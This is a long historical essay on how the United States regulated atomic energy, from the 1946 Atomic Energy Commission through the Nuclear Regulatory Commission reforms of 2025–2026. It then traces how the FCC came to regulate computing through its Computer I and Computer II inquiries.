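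The military kept a formal role through a Military Liaison Committee of Army and Navy representatives. The committee decided which matters related to military applications, and the commission had to consult it on all of them. It had no veto, but it could take objections to the Secretary of War or the Navy, who could appeal to the president. The president had to consent to any production of bombs at least once a year and could order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the military gained custody of nearly all American nuclear weapons from the Eisenhower administration onward.

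### What the commission did not control

The law based federal control on a material that officials could weigh and track. Enriched uranium and plutonium came only from a few enormous plants, all owned by the commission, so anyone who wanted a bomb needed something the government already held. This made the monopoly easier to enforce than radio licensing, since anyone with modest equipment could build a transmitter.

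The Atomic Energy Commission did not have authority over radiation in general. It could set safety standards for fissionable material and for "byproduct material," which the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 defined as radioactive material that came from making or using fissionable material. These categories left out three common sources of radiation. Radium occurs naturally, and doctors had used it against cancer for decades. X-ray machines produce radiation from electricity and contain no radioactive material. Particle accelerators make radioactive substances by firing charged particles at a target, with no need for uranium or plutonium.

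A hospital might treat one patient with cobalt-60 from a commission reactor and another with radium. Both give off penetrating gamma rays. The commission could take back the cobalt if the hospital handled it unsafely but had no such power over the radium. The act's general definition of atomic energy included energy from any "nuclear transformation," which is how radium decays, but the commission left radium and X-rays to the states. Some shoe stores used X-ray machines to check the fit of children's shoes, and states began to ban them only in the late 1950s. Congress did not bring radium sources and accelerator-made materials under the federal nuclear regulator until 2005.

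### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The 1946 act paired the new commission with a committee in Congress, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. It had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from either party in each group. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed," including about secret work. Every bill mainly about atomic energy went to the committee, and its members could send bills to the floor of both houses. Joint committees usually only study and report on a subject, and no other permanent one in modern times has had the power to handle legislation.

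The arrangement made sense because atomic energy was technical and mostly secret, and a small group could learn the subject and hear classified evidence without spreading it through Congress. The committee could also press the commission hard. It investigated claims of mismanagement in 1949, and its members pushed for the hydrogen bomb when the commission's own scientific advisers opposed a crash program. It also wrote major laws. According to Time's *What It Proposes*, the committee itself drafted the 1954 bill to let private companies produce atomic power.

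Critics thought the power of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy made it a poor check on the Atomic Energy Commission. Its members' influence depended on the growth of atomic energy, and they became some of its strongest advocates. Because the committee controlled both atomic energy legislation and access to classified information, other members of Congress had little basis for challenging it. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal argued in a 1963 study that the committee had taken over some of the executive branch's policymaking and so was partly responsible for decisions it was supposed to review. By the early 1970s, opponents of nuclear power were making a similar complaint about the commission, which both promoted reactors and judged their safety.

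Some senators also wanted more nuclear information for their decisions, and in July 1974 Stuart Symington introduced a bill to assure the Senate of getting it. A White House file at the Ford Library records that the House version would have made the Joint Committee report to both chambers, and that the committee voted unanimously to replace both bills with its own. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission soon afterward. In 1977 it abolished the committee and divided its work among several others. Congress may face a similar trade-off between expertise and independence if it takes up the current proposal for a select committee on AI.

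### Can one agency control information?

The act also gave the commission authority over information about atomic energy. It defined *Restricted Data* as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to produce power, except what the commission decided was safe to publish. Ordinary documents become classified only when an official decides to make them secret, but Restricted Data was secret from the start, even if a private person worked it out on their own. Critics later called such information "born secret."

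The criminal offense was narrower than the definition. Prosecutors had to show that a person disclosed the data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or with reason to believe the disclosure would do either. The commission could also ask a court to stop a violation before it happened.

The commission could control people inside the system fairly easily. The FBI investigated commission employees and anyone who needed access to Restricted Data under a commission contract or license. In the late 1940s the commission kept its work on the hydrogen bomb secret even from its own Military Liaison Committee. Outsiders were harder to control, but they sometimes cooperated. In 1950 the commission objected to an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe in *Scientific American*. The magazine changed the article and burned 3,000 copies it had already printed.

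Secrecy did not keep other governments from building bombs. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, helped by spies who had worked inside the Manhattan Project before the act passed. The act cut off Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the American bomb, and Britain tested its own in 1952. Congress relaxed the rules for close allies in 1958.

The fullest test of control over private citizens came in 1979. *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, had commissioned the freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about secrecy in the nuclear weapons program. Morland, who had no security clearance, worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb by reading published articles, visiting weapons plants and interviewing people who knew the field. In that design, X-rays from an ordinary atomic bomb compress a separate package of fusion fuel. When Congressman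 Ronald Dellums sent questions about plutonium production on Morland's behalf to the Department of Energy, which had inherited the commission's secrecy powers, the department classified the questions.

The magazine sent the department a draft for fact-checking. Officials replied that the draft contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it, but the editors refused. In March 1979 the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop publication, relying on the secrecy rules that Congress had carried over into the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

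Judge Robert Warren faced a strong presumption against *prior restraint*, an order that stops someone from publishing. American courts have rarely allowed one, and the Supreme Court had refused to in 1971, when the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren nevertheless granted a preliminary injunction. He compared publishing the article to publishing troop movements in wartime, which the Supreme Court had suggested in 1931 that the government could prevent. He did not think readers could build a hydrogen bomb from the article, but he accepted that it might help another country build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would harm freedom of the press, but that this was less serious than the risk of contributing to nuclear war by wrongly letting it publish.

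Secrecy also distorted the case. Morland and the editors refused security clearances because the clearances would have limited what they could write in future, so they could not attend the closed hearings. Their lawyers accepted clearances but could not tell their clients what they heard there.

The government's position then weakened outside the courtroom. In May a researcher for the defense found a report on hydrogen bomb design, which officials had declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, gave his own account of the design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. A Madison newspaper printed it on September 16, and the government dropped the case the next day. *The Progressive* ran Morland's article that November.

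The appeals court never ruled, so nobody knows whether the rule on Restricted Data is constitutional when applied to a private person's own work. The government had a sweeping statute, a sympathetic judge and one of its most important secrets to protect, yet it held the story back for only about six months. Several people had pieced together the same basic idea from public sources, and stopping one of them did not stop the others.

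Morland and Hansen described general principles. The detailed engineering of American weapons is harder to reconstruct and has mostly stayed secret, so the case doesn't show that all atomic secrecy was useless. Even a reader who understood the article would have needed plutonium or highly enriched uranium to build a bomb. Controls on these materials continued to work after the design idea became public, which suggests that they had always provided most of the protection against private bomb-makers.

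## Atomic energy opened to industry and divided among agencies, 1954–2026

In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors, mainly because it feared falling behind other countries. Britain was building a nuclear power station, and Thomas Murray of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had warned in 1953 that countries short of electricity would drift toward the Soviet Union if it led in nuclear power. The United States had no urgent need for the electricity. Walker and Wellock (2010), historians on the staff of the agency that licenses reactors today, conclude in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that Congress acted mostly to protect American prestige and to show that atomic energy had peaceful uses.

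The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 relaxed secrecy enough for companies to learn how reactors worked and let them build and run their own under license. The government still owned the fuel and lent it to them until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. The AEC kept its weapons work and also became responsible for encouraging a nuclear industry and protecting the public from its hazards.

A company needed two approvals. The first was a construction permit, which the AEC issued if it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run at its site without undue risk to the public, even if the company had not settled every part of the design. Once the company had finished building, it applied for a license to load fuel and operate. The AEC's staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, reviewed each application. Reactors were so new that the staff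 had few general standards to apply and judged each plant separately.

This made sense for an unfamiliar technology, but a company had already spent millions by the time it applied for the second approval, and the AEC also wanted the plant to open. Utilities hesitated to build nuclear plants because they cost more than coal plants. Democrats on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought the government should build reactors itself if companies would not, and a 1956 bill ordering the AEC to build six narrowly failed. Each private reactor therefore helped the AEC defend its policy. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great hazard was that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the industry at birth.

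### A reactor near Detroit

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor, later called Fermi 1, on Lake Erie within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. It was a fast breeder, a type that can make more fuel than it uses, and engineers understood it less well than water-cooled reactors. The advisory committee told the AEC privately that it lacked enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public.

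That June, while trying to convince a House committee that industry was making progress, AEC chairman Lewis Strauss mentioned that he would attend the groundbreaking in August, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. Murray revealed the experts' doubts to the same committee the next day. The AEC offered the Joint Committee the report only in confidence and refused to give Michigan's governor a copy. In August it approved the permit by three votes to one, with Murray dissenting, and labeled it "conditional." Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay a very important program.

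This is probably the clearest evidence that promotion affected a safety decision, because a commissioner who voted for the permit gave the program's schedule as his reason. The permit covered only construction, however. Labor unions sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the practice of licensing construction and operation separately. In October 1966, three years after the reactor first started up, a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, but nobody outside the plant was hurt.

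The Joint Committee's staff considered splitting the AEC after the Fermi dispute but advised against it, mainly because they doubted that a purely regulatory agency could recruit enough qualified people. In 1957 Congress instead wrote the advisory committee into law, made its reports on license applications public and required a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because Senator Clinton Anderson had attached them to a bill it badly wanted, the Price-Anderson Act, which provided up to $500 million in government money for accident claims beyond the $60 million that private insurers would cover.

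Insurers had inspected factory boilers because they had to pay for explosions. The Price-Anderson Act moved most of the insured risk of a reactor accident to the government, so insurers had less reason to inspect reactors, and safety depended more on the AEC's review.

### What the states could take over

The states were the first to take over some of the AEC's authority. They already regulated radium and X-ray machines, and by the late 1950s some were writing broader radiation rules without knowing how much authority Congress had left them. In 1959 Congress let the AEC sign an agreement with any governor whose state had an adequate program. The state then licensed most radioactive materials, including hospital cobalt and amounts of uranium or plutonium too small for a bomb, while the AEC had to keep control of reactors. Kentucky signed the first agreement in 1962, and about 40 states now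 have one.

Northern States Power was building a reactor at Monticello, on the Mississippi upstream from Minneapolis. In May 1969 Minnesota limited the plant's radioactive releases to about 3 percent of what the AEC allowed, and the company sued. According to the opinion on vLex, the two sides agreed that the only issue was whether the AEC's authority over these releases was exclusive.

A federal appeals court ruled for the company in September 1971, holding that Congress had implicitly preempted the field (ELR, *Northern States Power Co. v. Minnesota*, 1971). The court based much of its reasoning on the 1959 law, in which Congress listed what the AEC could hand over to a state and excluded reactors. The judges inferred that Congress wanted states to have no say over radiation from reactors. They also worried that overprotective states could stifle the industry. The Supreme Court affirmed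 in 1972 without writing an opinion.

Minnesota's limit was less extreme than it appeared in the lawsuit. Walker and Wellock report that in 1968 most plants released less than 3 percent of the AEC's limit for liquids and less than 1 percent for gases. In June 1971, while the appeal was pending, the AEC proposed design targets that were stricter than Minnesota's rule and would cut permitted releases by a factor of about 100. The state still lost the argument over who should set the limit.

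The AEC was also responding to John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at a laboratory it funded. In 1969 they estimated that if everyone in the country received the permitted dose, 17,000 more people would get cancer each year. They later raised the figure to 32,000. Most radiation experts thought the real risk was far smaller, because the AEC had set its limit for someone standing at a plant's fence all year, and the whole population could not live that close to a plant.

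In 1970 President Nixon gave part of the AEC's power over radiation limits to the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which he assembled from offices in several departments. The EPA would set limits for the general environment outside a plant's boundary, and the AEC would make each plant comply. The agencies soon disagreed about whether the EPA could set separate limits for particular types of plant, and in 1973 the White House budget office sided with the AEC. The EPA's 1977 standard covered the nuclear fuel cycle as a whole and limited any member of the public's dose to 25 millirem a year, one-twentieth of the AEC's old limit of 500. Americans receive roughly 300 millirem a year from natural sources.

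### Calvert Cliffs

In the late 1960s, members of Congress, state agencies and the press urged the AEC to make its licensees deal with the heat their plants released into rivers and lakes. Power plants draw in water to cool their steam and return it 10 to 20 degrees Fahrenheit warmer, which can harm fish, and nuclear plants release more of this heat than coal plants do. The AEC replied that the 1954 act gave it jurisdiction only over radiological hazards, and the Justice Department and the courts agreed. The AEC also opposed bills that would have given it power over the heat, unless Congress put coal plants under the same rule. This suggests that it was protecting the industry's competitive position as well as reading its statute carefully.

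The National Environmental Policy Act, which Nixon signed on January 1, 1970, required every federal agency to consider the environmental effects of its major decisions. The AEC complied narrowly. It would rely on other agencies' assessments, consider environmental issues at a licensing hearing only if someone raised them, and put off any such review until March 1971. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant on Chesapeake Bay sued, and in July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the AEC, writing that its "crabbed interpretation" made "a mockery of the Act." The AEC now had to weigh all of a plant's environmental effects itself, whether or not anyone objected.

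The decision gave the AEC more to consider and opponents of a plant a new ground for suing, while leaving the agency's authority intact. James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, chose not to appeal. In October he told industry executives not to expect the AEC to fight their "political, social, and commercial battles," and compared its role to a referee's.

### The breakup of 1974

By then the most damaging dispute was over emergency cooling. If a large pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, a backup system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. Until the mid-1960s the AEC had relied on the containment building to hold in the radiation if the backup failed. But reactors grew, and in 1967 its experts concluded that a melted core might break out of containment, so safety depended much more on the backup.

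The AEC had little evidence that the emergency cooling system would work. It had taken money from research on ordinary reactors to pay for work on the breeder reactor, over the protests of its own safety staff. In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho simulated a loss-of-coolant accident with an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the Joint Committee, while it wrote interim rules. It then held 135 days of public hearings, which filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript and in which its own experts disagreed about whether the rules were good enough.

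There is a strong case that the dual role made the AEC less candid, but it is harder to show that it made reactors less safe. The Idaho model differed from a real reactor in size and design, and when a larger test reactor ran the experiment with nuclear fuel in 1978, the emergency system cooled the core better than the engineers had predicted. Walker and Wellock, who are critical of the AEC's handling of the tests, add that its staff often imposed requirements that the industry opposed. A staff shortage also played a part, since the regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent from 1965 to 1970 while its caseload grew by about 600 percent.

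Both critics and supporters of nuclear power came to favor separating its regulation from its promotion. Critics wanted a regulator with no stake in selling reactors. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Nixon wanted an agency that would concentrate on licensing and do it faster. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent five-member commission, took over licensing and safety, while a new Energy Research and Development Administration took over research, promotion and weapons work. According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle 2025), the administration became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, and both agencies survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s.

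The division between the two agencies only roughly matched the division between civilian and military work. The Energy Department still supervised the safety of its own laboratories and weapons plants, so the conflict of 1954 continued there. In 1988 Congress set up a board to advise on the weapons plants, but gave it no power to issue orders. A clause of the 1974 act that became important in 2025 gave the NRC authority over government plants demonstrating new types of reactor if they supplied a utility's grid or were meant to show that the design was suitable for commercial use.

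Separating the agencies did not prevent the worst accident at an American nuclear power plant. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Very little radiation escaped. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but neither the NRC nor the industry had connected the reports. The NRC then required better training for operators, stationed at least two inspectors at each site, and made utilities plan for evacuating everyone within ten miles.

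### How the states regained influence

After *Northern States*, the states had no say in radiation safety, but they could still decide whether to allow a power plant. The Federal Power Act of 1935 had left them most decisions about power plants, and the 1954 act did not change that. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a working method of disposing of high-level waste, the intensely radioactive material left in spent fuel.

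Utilities argued that the law was really a safety regulation, and a federal trial court struck it down. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld it without dissent. California defended the law on economic grounds, arguing that without a disposal site, a plant could run out of room for its spent fuel and have to close, leaving customers to pay for it. The Court held that the federal government controls radiological safety, while states judge whether they need a plant, what kind it should be and what its power should cost. It declined to look for the legislators' real motives, partly because they may have had several and partly because a state could keep out nuclear plants on economic grounds anyway.

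A state therefore cannot require safer equipment at a nuclear plant, but it can refuse to allow the plant at all. This power is less precise than the one Minnesota wanted, but arguably greater. The evacuation rule also gave states influence, because the NRC could not force them to take part in planning. New York declined to cooperate over the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and in 1989 the owner agreed to hand the finished reactor to the state for dismantling before it had sold any power commercially. By then the NRC had changed its rule so that it could accept a utility's own plan, and the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire opened in 1990 despite opposition from Massachusetts.

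The 1954 act, like the 1946 act, did not require a license to mine uranium. In 2019 the Supreme Court relied on that limit when it upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining.

The country still has no permanent way to dispose of high-level waste, the problem behind California's law. The NRC licensed a company, Interim Storage Partners, to store spent fuel from distant reactors for 40 years at a private site in West Texas. Texas and a landowning oil company sued, arguing that Congress had allowed storage only at reactors and federal sites, and an appeals court agreed. In June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed 6–3 in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, because neither challenger had been a party to the licensing proceeding.

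The Court expressly left open whether the NRC can license such sites, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Supreme Court rules against Texas in interim storage case* (2025). Justice Kavanaugh still spent nearly a third of the majority opinion defending the NRC's authority, according to The Regulatory Review's *A Merits Non-Dodge* (2025), though those passages do not bind lower courts. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting with two colleagues, called the license unlawful. Under the ruling, a state must join the NRC's proceeding if it wants to challenge the result in court.

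### Radium and cyclotrons, 2005

The gap in the 1946 act around radium and accelerator-made materials lasted for nearly sixty years. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials worried that terrorists might use ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, and radium would work as well as reactor-made cobalt.

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 widened the definition of "byproduct material" to include concentrated sources of radium-226 and accelerator-made materials intended for commercial, medical or research use. This gave the NRC authority over materials such as fluorine-18, which hospitals make in a small accelerator called a cyclotron and inject into patients for PET scans. The NRC regulates the fluorine but not the cyclotron. The states and the Food and Drug Administration still regulate X-ray machines.

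### Did the NRC regulate too much?

Unlike the AEC, which critics had accused of going easy on the nuclear industry, the NRC has more often been accused of stifling it, a complaint nearly as old as the agency. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, a report by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, traces five decades of reform efforts, including what it calls a "near-death experience" in the 1990s.

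In Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), President Trump blamed the NRC for the decline in reactor construction. The order states that between 1954 and 1978 the government authorized 133 reactors that companies went on to complete, and that only two of those authorized since have entered commercial operation. It also claims that the NRC's practice of charging applicants by the hour rewards slow reviews.

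These figures show that construction collapsed, but they show little about why. Utilities ordered no new plants for years after 1978, as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became expensive, and the NRC could not license plants that utilities did not propose. It still granted full-power licenses to more than 40 reactors in the nine years after August 1980. The two recent reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took about four years to license and more than eleven to build. Their cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion, mostly because of problems during construction.

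The charge is stronger for new designs. NuScale, which makes small reactors, applied for approval of its first design at the end of 2016 and received final certification in January 2023, after spending more than $500 million on the design and application. Rules that the NRC added after Three Mile Island also forced companies to change plants already under construction, and every month of delay added interest. Regulation was probably one of several causes of the industry's decline, but the order treats it as nearly the only one.

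In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress had already directed the NRC to regulate efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting the use or benefits of nuclear energy. The 2025 order went further by adding "facilitating nuclear power" to the NRC's mission. This brings back some of the conflict between promoting and regulating nuclear power that Congress tried to remove in 1974, although the NRC, unlike the AEC, does not own reactors or make weapons.

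### The NRC since 2025

The order gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor and a year to decide whether an existing one could keep running. It also called for staff cuts and a rewrite of all the NRC's regulations, with proposals due within nine months and final rules by late November 2026. In June 2025 the president dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a cause.

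The NRC is behind schedule on the rewrite, having issued its main proposal on reactor licensing on July 1, 2026, more than four months after the deadline. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) puts the proposal at 553 pages. The agency did not finalize its first major change to the reactor rules until October. In November it announced a rule on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel whose doubts about Fermi 1 the AEC had tried to keep private. The rule limits the committee mainly to safety-significant issues and "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to an agency release, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026).

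The most disputed proposal, from July 2026, would set fixed thresholds for radiation doses and let some workers average their doses over several years. The NRC currently requires licensees to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are under the legal limit, because it has long assumed that any dose carries some risk, in proportion to its size. The executive order called that assumption unscientific. The effects of very small doses are hard to measure, so the evidence does not settle the question, but the National Academies endorsed the assumption in 2006 and the NRC rejected petitions to drop it in 2021.

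Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur objected in a September letter posted on the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) website. They counted 27 separate rulemakings under the order and asked whether anyone had assessed their combined effect on safety. They also asked what evidence would lead the NRC to restore a rule it had removed. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, has defended the agency's autonomy while arguing that rising demand for power requires faster decisions (Acharya 2026, *'Independence does not mean isolation'*).

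The NRC has to do this work with fewer people. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in *Nuclear Power* (2026) that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 employees between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement, from a workforce of fewer than 3,000. The ADVANCE Act had given the NRC new powers to hire directly and pay more, but by July 2026 it had used only the power to award bonuses, giving 18 people a total of $335,000. Finding regulators is still difficult, as it was in 1957, when that difficulty was an argument against a separate agency.

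### Reactors that bypass the NRC

A second order of May 2025, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (Executive Order 14301), moved some reactors out of the NRC's jurisdiction without a new statute. The president found that advanced reactors are for research, and do not demonstrate "suitability for commercial application," if they sell no commercial power and stay under sufficient Energy Department control. Under the 1974 act, demonstrating that suitability would have put them under the NRC. He directed the department to approve at least three privately built test reactors, with the aim of starting a chain reaction in each by July 4, 2026.

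The department chose 11 projects, and its *Unleashing Commercial Nuclear Power in the United States* page announced that a fourth reactor had reached that point on the day of the deadline. Oklo's Groves reactor near Lockhart, Texas, followed in August, less than a year after the company broke ground. In November the department cleared it for unrestricted operation. According to World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026), Oklo will use the reactor to train staff and test capabilities relevant to its planned Aurora power plant.

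That makes the order's distinction look weak, since Oklo wants the results to help it build a commercial plant. The department can reply that nearly all reactor research eventually has a commercial use, and that it could test very little if the 1974 clause covered every reactor whose results a company might later use. The Groves reactor also sells no electricity, so the other half of the clause does not apply to it.

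The department's decisions now affect commercial licensing too. Under its October 2026 rule, the NRC lets an applicant cite an earlier authorization from the Energy Department or the Department of War (formerly Defense) as evidence that a design's safety features work. The executive order had called for the NRC to review only new risks, not those the departments had already addressed. The final rule is somewhat more cautious. Applicants must show how the earlier approval satisfies the NRC's own requirements and account for any change in design, site or hazards. The NRC still makes its own safety finding, but some of its evidence will come from a department whose job includes getting reactors built.

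## Computers without a computer agency, 1955–2005

In 1954, the year Congress let private companies own reactors, General Electric received a UNIVAC computer in Louisville for business use. The company needed no license for it. A computer used neither fissionable material nor a radio frequency, so Congress had no obvious basis for regulating it. Over the next fifty years, several agencies each gained authority over some part of computing. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gained the most, because computers increasingly communicated over telephone lines.

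### From automation to the computer utility

Congress first took up computers as a possible threat to jobs. In October 1955, Representative Wright Patman of Texas held nine days of hearings on automation, where witnesses described computers that processed insurance claims and machines that ran with little supervision. According to *Lessons From 1955* (Frazier 2025), Patman's subcommittee advised the government to pay for retraining, collect better labor statistics, and keep the economy growing so that displaced workers could find other jobs. It also thought companies that automated should bear the human costs. None of the recommendations Frazier describes would have created a regulator, as one might expect from a subcommittee on economic stabilization. Frazier admires their breadth and wants Congress to approach AI in the same way, but they dealt with work and did not address how the machines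 themselves should be regulated.

The idea that the government might regulate computing like telephone service arose in the 1960s, when a typical IBM computer rented for about $30,000 a month. Engineers at MIT and elsewhere had found a way for many people to share one machine. The computer worked on each person's job in turn for a tiny fraction of a second, so each seemed to have it to himself. A customer with a terminal and a telephone line could share the machine from another city. Robert Fano, who led the MIT project, compared the arrangement to an electric company, and others began to call it a *computer utility*.

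The comparison rested partly on a rule of thumb called Grosch's law, which held that a computer's power rises with the square of its price. A $2 million machine should then do the work of four $1 million machines, at half the cost per calculation. If that held at every size, the cheapest arrangement would be a few very large computers serving everyone, and small competitors would fail. Economists already used this argument, known as natural monopoly, to justify giving AT&T a protected market in return for regulated prices. Douglas Parkhill, whose 1966 book popularized the idea of a computer utility, thought computer power had become a likely candidate for treatment as a public utility.

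Grosch's law stopped holding when cheap microprocessors made small machines a better value, and the market for shared computing fell well short of forecasts. *The Network Utility* (Werbach 2011) reports that analysts in the late 1960s expected that market to grow from $70 million in 1968 to more than $1 billion in 1973. If Grosch's law had held, the case for a computer regulator would have been much stronger.

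The other reason to expect regulation was that computers communicated over telephone lines. In 1964 the Bunker Ramo Corporation, which sent stock prices to terminals in brokers' offices, developed a version that also let brokers place trades and send one another messages. AT&T and Western Union refused to lease it the lines. They argued that carrying messages between customers was the business of a common carrier, and that Bunker Ramo had no authority to be one. The company replied that messages between brokers made up only about 2 percent of the traffic. Western Union then introduced a nearly identical service of its own. Bunker Ramo complained to the FCC but settled with AT&T and withdrew the product before the FCC ruled.

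### Ancillary jurisdiction

The FCC opened an inquiry into computers and communications in November 1966, but the Communications Act of 1934 did not mention computers. In a case about cable television, the Supreme Court addressed how far the agency could regulate a technology that its statute did not name.

Early cable systems picked up broadcast signals with a tall antenna and sent them by wire to homes with poor reception. In 1959 the FCC said it did not intend to regulate them and would instead ask Congress for a law, according to the summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Southwestern Cable Co.* (1968). Congress did not pass one. By the mid-1960s cable companies were bringing Los Angeles stations into San Diego, and a San Diego broadcaster complained that it would lose its audience. The FCC barred the companies from expanding into new parts of the area until it held a hearing.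 An appeals court ruled that the FCC had no authority to do this.

The Supreme Court reversed. The 1934 act applies to "all interstate and foreign communication by wire or radio," and cable is communication by wire. The act also made the FCC responsible for broadcasting, which unregulated cable might undermine. The Court therefore allowed regulation "reasonably ancillary" to the FCC's responsibilities for television broadcasting. Lawyers call this power *ancillary jurisdiction*. The FCC can use it only when the subject falls within the act's general reach and the rule helps the FCC carry out a duty the act names.

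The second condition proved to be a real limit. In 1972 the U.S. Supreme Court applied the doctrine again and upheld, by one vote, a rule requiring larger cable systems to produce some programs themselves. In 1979 it struck down rules that made cable companies open channels to outside users. The Court found that these rules imposed common carrier duties on cable, although the act said that broadcasters were not to be treated as common carriers. Because the FCC was relying on its duties concerning broadcasting to regulate cable, it could not impose on cable companies what the act forbade it to impose on broadcasters.

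### The first Computer Inquiry and the hybrid service

More than sixty organizations sent over 3,000 pages to the FCC's 1966 inquiry, later called Computer I, according to Dunn in *Policy Issues Presented by the Interdependence of Computer and Communications Services*. The FCC hired the Stanford Research Institute to digest them. The institute produced seven reports but warned that the information was too incomplete to guide far-reaching decisions. In October 1966, Bernard Strassburg, head of the FCC's common carrier bureau, had told an audience of computer professionals that three issues were unresolved: who could enter which business, what lines would cost, and how to protect private information. The FCC's rules dealt mainly with the first of these issues.

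In March 1971 the FCC voted four to three not to regulate data processing. It had found the market competitive, with more than 800 service bureaus and over 1,000 banks selling computer services. Telephone and telegraph companies could enter this market only through a separate corporation with its own books, officers, staff and computers. The telephone and telegraph companies had idle computers at off-peak hours, and the FCC worried that they would charge the cost of a computing business to telephone customers. AT&T could not enter at all, because it had agreed in a 1956 antitrust settlement to stick to regulated communications.

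The FCC decided which services to regulate by looking at what the computer did. The federal appeals court in New York explained the categories in *GTE Service Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (1973). The FCC regulated message switching, in which a computer stores a message and forwards it unaltered when a line is free. It did not regulate remote-access data processing, in which a customer uses a distant computer over a phone line to sort, store or calculate. For *hybrid* services, which combined the two, the FCC would decide case by case which part predominated.

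Suppose a company runs a computer for a chain of lumberyards, each with a terminal on a leased telephone line. At closing, a clerk types in the day's sales, and the computer returns a list of what to reorder. Under Computer I this is remote-access data processing, so the company needs no permission. The telephone company must lease it the line at a regulated price.

Now the company adds a feature that lets the Peoria yard ask the Rockford yard for spare plywood. The computer forwards the message unchanged, which is message switching, so the service becomes a hybrid. If messages are a small part of the service, as Bunker Ramo said they were of its own, it probably stays unregulated. If the clerks come to use it mostly for messages, the company may become a common carrier, with rates to file and perhaps no legal right to operate, even though its computer, lines and customers have not changed.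 The company cannot be sure of its status in advance, because it depends on how customers use the service.

The telephone and telegraph companies challenged the separation rules, and the Second Circuit upheld most of them. It struck down a rule that barred a carrier from buying data processing from its own affiliate and another that barred the affiliate from using the carrier's name. The court thought the main rules protected telephone customers, for whom the FCC was responsible, while these two protected competition in data processing, a market the FCC had declined to regulate. The FCC could control a telephone company's entry into computing to protect telephone service, but it could not manage the computing market.

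### The second inquiry: basic and enhanced services

The hybrid test failed because computers came to be used for both communications and data processing. Telephone exchanges became computers, and office terminals began to process data before sending it. In the mid-1970s AT&T proposed offering a terminal that could store and correct text. The FCC's staff considered this data processing, but the commissioners overruled them. The agency opened a second inquiry in 1976.

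In its 1980 decision, known as Computer II, the FCC replaced its test based on the kind of computing involved with a distinction between basic and enhanced services. A *basic service* offered plain transmission from one point to another. A service was *enhanced* if it also changed the content, code or format of what the customer sent, gave the customer different or restructured information, or let the customer interact with stored information. Basic service remained regulated, with the same published rates for every customer. The FCC left enhanced services unregulated, along with telephones, terminals and other equipment on the customer's premises.

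The lumberyard service is now easy to classify. It is enhanced because the computer turns sales figures into an order list. Adding messages between yards does not change that, so nobody has to measure how much of the traffic is messages. The leased line beneath the service is basic, and the telephone company must sell it to the Chicago firm on the same terms as to anyone else. If the telephone company wants to compete for the lumberyards' business, it must charge itself the published rate for the line. AT&T also had to use a separate subsidiary, but the FCC released other carriers from that requirement.

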